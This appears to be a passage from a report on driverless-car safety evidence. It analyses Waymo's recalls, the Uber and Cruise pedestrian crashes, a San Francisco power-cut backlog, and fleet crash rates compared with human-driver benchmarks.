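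None of these experiments compared a simulated crash rate with one from public roads. Feng and colleagues checked their reweighted results against plain simulation with the same traffic model, which is strong evidence that the reweighting works but not that the traffic model is right. The closest evidence on how simulation differs from reality concerns individual failures, and comes from the partial match for road images and from the FADE trials, in which a real vehicle reproduced most but not all of the selected simulated violations.

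### Using the estimate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An accelerated estimate could support a safety case if engineers also addressed the risks that the estimate's error margin does not cover.

Engineers could also run plain simulations to look for failures in situations the altered traffic doesn't cover. By the 3/*p* rule, three million plain runs with no such failures would show, with 95% confidence, that they occur less than once in a million runs. Together with the 10,000 altered runs, this would still be only about 3% of the original 100 million. Lowering the limit to one in ten million would take 30 million plain runs, which would undo much of the reduction in runs.

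The estimate should also include uncertainty about the natural probabilities. If road data show only that sharp cut-ins happen between once in 5,000 and once in 20,000 runs, the failure rate in the earlier example could be from 0.5 to 2 per million. Narrowing that range requires more road data rather than more simulation.

Engineers could check the simulator by predicting how often a fleet will brake hard or narrowly avoid a collision in its next million miles, then comparing the prediction with what happens. These events are common enough to compare without waiting for crashes. A match would make the traffic model more credible, at least for near misses.

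Engineers need to add an allowance to a simulated crash rate for causes that the simulator omits. Suppose a simulator without clock faults gives a crash rate of 0.1 per million miles, and a fleet has driven ten million miles without a clock fault. By the 3/*p* rule, the engineers can conclude only that clock faults occur less than 0.3 times per million miles. Unless fault-injection tests show that the car usually handles a clock fault safely, they have to count every clock fault as a crash, so they can claim a crash rate of no better than about 0.4 per million miles (0.1 from simulation plus 0.3 for clock faults).

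## Recalls and investigations of driverless vehicles in service

A failure can get past every test and appear only once a company's cars are in service. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA and repair it, which is called a recall. Driverless taxi companies usually own their cars and fix them with software updates, so a recall rarely takes a car off the road. Recall reports are public and, unlike open-source bug records or laboratory experiments, cover failures that a commercial company's own tests did not prevent.

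Some of these recalls and investigations involve interaction failures, which occur only when several conditions are present at once. Others involve recognition failures, in which one part of the software misreads the road and the other parts respond normally to the wrong information. A single scene containing an object that triggers the error can expose a recognition failure.

Waymo has filed at least eight recalls since the start of 2024. The last column of the table is a judgement based on Waymo's descriptions, not a category NHTSA uses.

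| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup truck on tow | Recognition |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole | Interaction |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Recognition |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Interaction |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into a flooded lane | Wrong response to a hazard the car had detected |
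| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Unknown |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Mishandled an officer's hand signals | Probably interaction |

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and drove on

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus driver folds the arm back. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving past school buses while the arm was still out, after first slowing or stopping.

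The cause was a conflict between two functions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo completed. When the software determines that a Waymo car is blocking a priority vehicle, a group that includes public buses and school buses, the car moves out of the way. This function had existed for some time without causing problems at school buses. Then Waymo's software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

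This failure is the clearest public example of a hidden dependency in a commercial driverless fleet. Each function makes sense on its own. Nobody had rewritten the priority function, and the new prediction method may well have outperformed the old one in its own tests. But the priority function depended on the old method, which apparently never led it to treat a loading school bus as a vehicle trying to get past.

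Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the bus's arm had folded back. Waymo noticed the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes another incident in Atlanta from the same day, which news media had reported. A Waymo car approached a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and away along the bus's other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

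By then Waymo's engineers were studying a rise in such events, and they found the clash that month. On 30 October, a company committee decided to release a repair ahead of the normal schedule, and the repair reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The repaired software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December.

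#### A test long enough to show the fault

The faulty cars could have passed an obvious test, which would put a school bus with flashing lights in front of the car and check that the car stops, because they often did stop. A test that exposed the fault would have had to keep the bus in place for as long as children take to board, with the car positioned where it could appear to block the bus or another priority vehicle. It would also have had to run the new prediction method and the old priority function together, and pass the car only if it waited until the bus's stop arm folded back. Engineers who suspected a conflict between the method and the function could easily have built this test.

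Testers might also have found the fault without suspecting it, by running enough ordinary school bus encounters. In October 2025, NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so the cars covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and mid-November. They received twelve citations in that distance, or one per 1.5 million miles. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in 5,000 miles, the fault led to a citation in about one encounter in 300. By the 3/*p* rule, about 900 realistic encounters would then have given testers a 95% chance of seeing it. Testers would have needed 4.5 million miles of road driving for the same chance.

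The true failure rate was probably higher, because many violations, like the one on 22 September, do not lead to a citation. So the failure was rare per mile driven but not especially rare per school bus encountered. Timing may be another reason road tests missed it, since tests of an August release probably fell partly in the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

#### Why most of the violations followed the repair

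Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service around schools, but in December 2025 the company said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not do so, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Eleven months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a repair has worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars and that NHTSA found most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo completed the repair.

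This is compatible with Waymo's list of 12 citations, which all came before the end of the repair, because Waymo counted only citations that it had traced to one fault, while NHTSA counted cars that passed school buses for any reason. The Austin car whose remote agent wrongly answered "No" in January 2026 belongs in NHTSA's count, but the priority function need not have played any part in that case. Other drivers may also have misled the agent. NTSB found that four human drivers had already passed the bus by the time the agent replied, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it.

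The difference in mileage also complicates the comparison. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. The period after the repair was much longer, and Waymo's weekly mileage had doubled by February 2026. Suppose NHTSA had found 100 violations, 40 during the 18 million miles before the repair and 60 during the next 50 million. The rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 1.2 per million miles, so the repair could have prevented many violations even though most of the 100 occurred after it, but a serious problem would have remained.

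School districts have supplied many of the known cases. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Claims Journal gives no dates for the 19, while Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, says they all happened after the update. Wilson also reports Waymo's response that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is some evidence of improvement, but a citation depends on someone recording the violation and acting on it, so a count of violations per bus encounter would be much more convincing. The query was still open in late November.

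### One pole and four conditions

The recall that followed a collision with a utility pole shows how many ordinary circumstances a failure can require. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface on which cars could drive.
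- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", which is apparently an estimate of how much harm a collision with it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

The crash involved an interaction between the map, the perception software and the planner. The last condition is the easiest to overlook because it is the absence of something. A rubbish bin beside the pole could have prevented the crash, but it would also have hidden the fault from anyone testing in that alley. If each of the four conditions held in one pull-over in ten, independently of the others, all four would coincide once in 10,000 pull-overs.

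To expose the problem, a test therefore needed an exposed pole, a map without the edge, a pull-over that ended at the pole, and otherwise empty surroundings. A closed-track test with a carefully prepared map would have missed the problem because the map would have included the edge. Waymo said that its updates would make the map meet the company's own specifications near poles, which suggests that an automatic check against those specifications could have flagged the alley without any driving.

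Removing any one of the four conditions prevents the failure. Waymo addressed two of them by improving the software's response to poles and adding the missing edges to the map. All 672 cars had both repairs by 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

### Failures of a single part

One recall followed two collisions in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Neither collision injured anyone.

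Waymo called the arrangement "exceptionally rare", which may have been true, but once the pickup was on the road, each Waymo car that came up behind it was likely to make the same mistake because they all ran the same software. A test needed only one unusual element, the angled pickup with its rear wheels turned so that it did not follow the tow truck's path.

In the flooded-road recall, the car did recognise the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads. The car would have passed a test of its perception software, and also a test that checked only whether it slowed down. To reveal the fault, a test had to include deep water on a fast road and require the car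 to stop.

NHTSA is also investigating the Santa Monica collision of January 2026, in which no part of the system is known to have misread anything. NHTSA reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of a primary school, at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. It is unclear whether the car should have been driving at about 17 mph there, and no pass-or-fail test can settle that until someone decides how cautious a driverless car has to be beside a row of parked cars at a school.

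### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that one Waymo car in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more on 19 April, failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of planned closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a freeway lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo said the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. In the first case, hazard avoidance conflicted with another function and overrode it. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars each explanation applied to.

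The first kind takes a more elaborate test. Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle, with a line of cones beside its lane. If a tester leaves out the cones, the car correctly moves over. If the tester leaves out the vehicle, the car correctly stays in its lane. Only a test with both can show whether the car treats the gap between two cones as an escape route. (Waymo did not name the hazards involved, so the stopped vehicle is only an example.)

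Waymo took its cars off freeways again the day after the May incidents and filed a recall with NHTSA on 17 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be inside one. Like the school-bus repair, this changed which function takes priority when two conflict, so engineers also need to test that a car does not now stay behind a hazard it should avoid. Outside the car, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered one.

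Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole fleet had the new software by 29 June. But Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The eight presumably include those involving the three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, a date given in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026).

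If so, 18 of the 24 freeway incidents listed for the year happened on just four days, as one would expect when many identical cars pass the same closure. This clustering also affects how much a period without incidents can show. More than three months passed between the cars' return and the first of the autumn incidents, and the fleet must have driven many freeway miles in that time. But if the software fails only at certain unusual layouts, the relevant number is how many of those layouts the cars encountered, which may have been very small.

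#### California's ban and the second recall

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the agency cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then stopped driving on freeways in every market. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second such halt in California that year. The ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

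The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280, where the highway patrol was running a "traffic break". Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes how a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. A Waymo car tried to overtake, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. A car could detect and track the patrol car perfectly and still fail here, because it must also understand that the weaving means "stay behind me". A test would have needed a police car weaving like this, with open road visible beyond it.

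Waymo filed a second freeway recall, 26E086, on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles. It had not yet finished a repair, so the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways until it does. Waymo had handled the flooded roads similarly, by excluding places and weather in which a car was more likely to meet deep water. Narrowing the ODD like this works even when engineers do not yet know how the parts of the software interacted, as long as they can tell where the failure will happen.

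### When the software loses track of a person

Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where police or emergency staff direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision involving a Waymo car that had been following an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

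A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry will normally act on the last signal. To do the same, software has to recognise the gesture, remember the officer's position and instruction while the officer is hidden, and let that instruction override whatever else it detects, such as a green light or a gap in the traffic. The public descriptions do not show which of these steps failed. A car could pass any number of hand-signal tests with a clear view of the officer and still fail when that view is blocked. A suitable test would hide the officer for different lengths of time after the signal and before it is safe to move.

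In Tempe in 2018, Uber's software lost track of a person because it discarded her history whenever it reclassified her, and a pause before braking added to the delay. A simulator that gave the planner a perfect label for every object would never have triggered that sequence, because the label would not have changed. Reproducing the failure in a test would have required realistic sensor data for a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road away from a crosswalk, with the classifier, tracker, predictor and braking logic running together.

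Engineers could easily test the scene once they had a recording of it. According to the NTSB's report on the crash, Uber replayed the approach with software from later in 2018. The revised system correctly classified the woman about 4.5 seconds before the time of the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

#### The Cruise car that pulled over

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The car braked but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

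Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some kinds of collision, because a car that stops in a traffic lane after a minor scrape is itself a hazard, and to stay still after others. According to the engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, the software misjudged where the woman was relative to the car and therefore classified the collision as a side impact, although the car had run her over. The cars were designed to pull over after a side impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and attributed the fault to the collision-detection software, saying that it could arise after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path.

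A wrong position estimate, a collision classifier and a sensible rule about blocking traffic combined to injure a person whom the car had already hit. Many tests could not have revealed this because they end when the car hits something, and most of the search tools described earlier have the same limit. A test for this failure would have to continue after the impact, with a person lying partly under the car, and check that the car stayed where it was.

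Cruise estimated that a similar event would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, ruling out a failure that rare through road testing takes 30 million to 300 million failure-free miles. A single simulation of the scene might have revealed the failure if someone had thought to run it.

### A power cut and a queue of questions

Some dependencies appear only when many cars are on the road. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at intersections, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

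Waymo later said that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

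This can happen suddenly. Suppose 20 remote agents are free and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, there is hardly any wait. If requests double to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request is behind 200 others and will take five minutes to reach an agent. The waiting cars also block other traffic, including other Waymo cars.

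Each car behaved as its designers intended. The failure came from the interaction between the unlit traffic lights, the confirmation rule, the number of remote staff and the size of the fleet. A test with one car at one dark intersection would have passed, because an agent would have answered at once. Engineers needed to test the whole service, with hundreds of simulated cars sending confirmation requests to a realistic number of agents. Companies that run telephone exchanges and websites routinely do this kind of load testing, but the unit, interface and vehicle tests of the V model do not include it.

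Remote staff answered the cars' questions too late during the San Francisco power cut, and gave a wrong answer in the Austin school bus case. Having cars ask fewer questions helps reduce the delays, but it leaves each car to judge more situations alone, which makes its own judgement more important.

### What the recall reports omit

The "Description of the cause" field on NHTSA's recall form is blank or marked as not reported in the five Waymo reports on the pickup truck, the pole, the school buses, the flooded lane and the construction zones. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from a few sentences elsewhere on the form.

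The reports contain even less information about testing. Waymo wrote that it deployed the school-bus repair after "successful validation", but it did not describe that validation or list any tests of the August release that introduced the fault. A reader therefore cannot tell whether Waymo had no test in which a school bus stayed stopped for long enough, had such a test but the clash happened not to occur, or saw a warning sign and judged it unimportant. Better scenario coverage could supply a missing test, but a test that ran without producing the clash would support the stronger claim that tests leave out conditions found on the road.

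NHTSA asked Waymo for much of this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a week before the school-bus recall. The agency told Waymo to describe every test, simulation and analysis related to the violations, including the criteria used, and to provide copies of all the documents, including drafts. It also asked about every relevant design change since March 2020 and how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the figure needed to turn a count of violations into a failure rate. None of these details appears in the recall report.

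Companies also write the reports themselves. In 2024, Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report about the San Francisco crash that left out the dragging. Waymo's recalls show no sign of anything similar, and they describe some of the failures in useful detail. But the cause given in a recall is usually the company's own explanation. The continuing school-bus violations also show that a repair based on a correct explanation of one fault may not stop the failure.

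Recalls give a one-sided picture of testing because they list only the faults that reached the road. Nobody outside a company knows how many faults its engineers caught beforehand. If Waymo's tests had missed five interaction failures, its recalls would look the same whether the tests had caught 1,000 others or none. Recalls can show that some hidden dependencies get past testing, and how they work, but not what proportion get past.

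### Why Waymo appears so often

Nearly all the recent cases involve Waymo, probably mainly because its fleet is so large. A fault that leads to one recorded violation per 1.5 million miles, as the school-bus fault did, would cause two or three violations a week at Waymo, which drives four million miles a week. A company with the same fault and 20 cars that each drove 1,000 miles a week would see one violation about every 75 weeks, and might treat it as an oddity or replace the software before it happened. NHTSA used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it had a media report of only one incident in Atlanta but judged from Waymo's mileage that earlier ones were likely.

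Waymo's failures are also easier for outsiders to see. Its cars are recognisable and have no driver, so bystanders film them, and the school buses in Austin carry cameras that record any vehicle passing the stop arm. In a car with a human supervisor, the driver may brake before a mistake becomes a violation, and the software's error may go unreported.

Waymo's recall count is partly a result of its own monitoring and reporting. The company monitors its cars closely enough to have noticed the first school-bus event without a citation, and it issued a recall over the utility pole after one low-speed collision that injured nobody. A less careful company might have repaired the software and filed nothing. These practices do not excuse the repeated freeway and school-bus failures, which continued after Waymo had told regulators of a repair, but they do mean that companies cannot be ranked by safety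 from their number of recalls. Another operator may have fewer recalls because it has driven few miles or does little monitoring. A fair comparison requires each fleet's mileage and a common definition of failure.

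## What fleet crash rates show

Recalls reveal individual faults, but a crash rate includes the effect of every fault that has hurt someone, even if engineers never found it. Calculating one requires both crashes and miles. American companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund.)

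By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). The company compares its crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the percentage reduction and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the counts in the table. For example, 55 fewer serious crashes is a 94.8% reduction, so the expected number for human drivers was 58 and Waymo had 3.

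| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's city percentages imply the same total of three serious crashes, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. A fleet whose long-run average was anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes could plausibly have had three, but even 8.8 is only 15% of 58. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human benchmark as exact, so the benchmark needs checking too.

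### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the right one to compare with a fleet's, because a fleet records a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes instead would nearly halve the human rate.

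One of Waymo's two adjustments accounts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. The company divides the injury-crash rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without this step, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

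The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have five injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and they split their miles evenly between the two, for an average of three. A taxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.2. Waymo reweights the human rates this way, but it can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

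### The insurance institute's count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS announcement. They collected the crash reports that all operators sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They then removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or occurred under manual driving, which left 736 crashes. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

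Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the judgement about which incidents people would report. The sample contained 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars, and counting all of them would have given 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. But the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they left out, which seems unlikely. They also counted doubtful cases. Of the 64 crashes they included, 39 were "maybe", and without those the reduction would have been 88%.

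Results varied by city. Waymo's rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with the 1.9 expected of human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate in Austin could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there than expected of human drivers.

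Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for Phoenix is 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, the same as the institute's, and the two nearly agree in Los Angeles. For San Francisco, however, Waymo uses 4.6 and the institute 1.3. The institute's figure covers a wide region that includes Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in the dense city, so a higher benchmark is reasonable, though perhaps not one 3.6 times as high. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. If that part of the benchmark were too high by the same factor, correcting it would lower the expected total to 34, and Waymo's three crashes would still be a 91% reduction.

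Some of the advantage comes from how the service operates. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo car was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large, so empty cars cannot be the main explanation. Slower streets may explain more. Nearly half of the 64 crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, but Teoh and colleagues could not test this explanation because they had no mileage data by speed limit.

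Both studies also depend on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports. Quartz reports criticism that too little of the evidence comes from independent evaluations. The institute's study partly addresses this because outsiders analyzed the data, though they did not collect it.

### Other companies

No other operator has a comparable record. The institute found 50 police-reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but could not calculate a rate for either without mileage data. NHTSA (2026) classified 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 by type and circumstances, which is useful for purposes other than calculating crash rates.

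Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers crash reports from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several smaller cities, reported two. In one of the May Mobility crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, which stopped the car from steering. Tesla reported none, but it redacts nearly all the details of its reports. For a small fleet, reporting no injuries is also weak evidence of safety. A fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate would have a 71% chance of reporting no injuries over 500,000 miles.

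Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, announced in February 2026 that it had driven 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

### Deaths and serious injuries

In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a law firm's review of the records, Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026.

The first was in San Francisco in January 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, a Tesla going about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car at a red light. Police arrested the Tesla's driver.

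Waymo's federal filing, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a crash in Tempe in September 2025. A Waymo car had slowed to 8 mph to turn right and was yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle hit its rear corner. The rider fell, and a passing car struck him and drove off. Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) adds that the driver of that car faces a charge of failing to stop.

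The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV hit a man crossing the street and threw him into the rear side of an empty Waymo car, which had detected him and slowed. Police said nobody was at fault, according to EVwire.

None of these accounts blames the Waymo car, but they don't establish that it was faultless. Federal crash reports contain the company's own description and assign no fault, and the charge in Tempe concerns what the other driver did after the collision, not why the motorcycle hit the Waymo car. Waymo's statistics count every crash in which another road user or object touches one of its cars, regardless of fault. This is fair because the human benchmark does the same.

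On this basis, Waymo's fleet had been in two fatal crashes by the end of June 2026. In the institute's data, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six over Waymo's distance, but a fleet no safer than they are would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to publish a separate comparison for deaths. Its fleet has covered almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation requires no deaths over the distance. Counting only deaths that Waymo's cars caused might bring the total to zero, but the human rate would then also have to leave out drivers who were not to blame.

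The San Francisco and Tempe deaths both meet Waymo's definition of a serious crash, so they are presumably two of the three in its data. That leaves only one non-fatal serious crash, which looks low. Teoh and colleagues found two crashes between 2021 and 2024 that Waymo had reported as causing serious injury. Reyes counts four more reports labelled serious, with hospital treatment, from June 2025 to July 2026. One was probably a June crash in Scottsdale. According to Waymo's filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo car and its driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

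Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it lists the case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. Some of the six may not qualify, and Waymo may still be waiting for reports on others. If all six counted, along with the two deaths, the total would be eight and the reduction 86%, with an interval of 73% to 94%. The published 95% may therefore be somewhat too high, but the conclusion still holds.

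### Why hidden faults and few injuries can go together

These results are compatible with the recall reports. Most injuries come from ordinary mistakes, such as running a red light or misjudging a turn. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its cars had 15. A system that rarely makes these mistakes can have many strange faults and still hurt far fewer people than human drivers do, as long as the faults seldom come up or seldom cause injury. The school-bus fault, for instance, led to 12 citations and no known collisions.

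The crash rate also limits how much harm undiscovered faults can have done so far. To cancel out Waymo's advantage, they would have had to cause another 841 injury crashes, or one every 320,000 miles. Failures that frequent would not stay hidden for long, because the fleet drives that distance in about 13 hours.

Other road users initiated most of the crashes. Understanding AI reviewed the reports of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Only four had mixed or unclear fault, although the reviewers thought that bad choices of where to stop had contributed to some of the others. The crash rate is therefore a poor measure of how often the software fails. It includes cases where a car behaving perfectly is hit at a red light, and it leaves out errors such as driving into a closed lane without hitting anything.

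### Eight weeks of one version

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company says that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that vehicle-safety researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, and even different manufacturers. It also says that recent driving makes up most of the total. Its cars had driven 171 million miles by December 2025, so the following six months added 100 million.

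But a customer rides with only the current version of the software. Suppose Waymo replaces its software every eight weeks, which is about how long the release with the school-bus fault was in wide use. At four million miles a week, the fleet drives 32 million miles on each version, less than an eighth of the total. The table shows how many crashes to expect in that distance.

| Outcome | At the human rate | At Waymo's average rate |
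|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 121 | 22 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 52 | 9 |
| Serious injury or death | 7 | 0.35 |
| Death | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Eight weeks is long enough to confirm that a software version causes far fewer injuries than human drivers do, but much too short to show that it causes no more serious injuries than the previous version. If an update tripled the rate of serious crashes, the fleet would still have a 35% chance of having none before the next update. Eight weeks without a fatal crash supports only the claim that the fatal crash rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than four times the human rate.

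The average can also hide a bad software version. If one eight-week release had been no better than human drivers, it would have added about six serious crashes to Waymo's three. The published reduction would then have been 84%, which still looks excellent.

### New roads and shared mistakes

Waymo's average crash rates apply only to the kinds of roads in its comparison, which are surface streets in five areas with little snow. Its performance has carried over well between cities. In Atlanta, where human drivers have over three times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix, its cars had 87% fewer than the benchmark. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan whom Waymo (2026) quotes, said that consistency across locations strengthens the conclusions. But the comparison excludes freeways, where the company has had its most persistent problems with construction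 zones, and the surface-street figures can't be used to estimate the risk there.

A faulty update can also spread the same mistake to every car in a fleet within days, whereas one person's bad habit doesn't spread to millions of other drivers overnight. The June 2026 construction-zone recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In Wuhan in April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over the city at about the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fleet could have a low crash rate for years without that record giving any warning of such an event.

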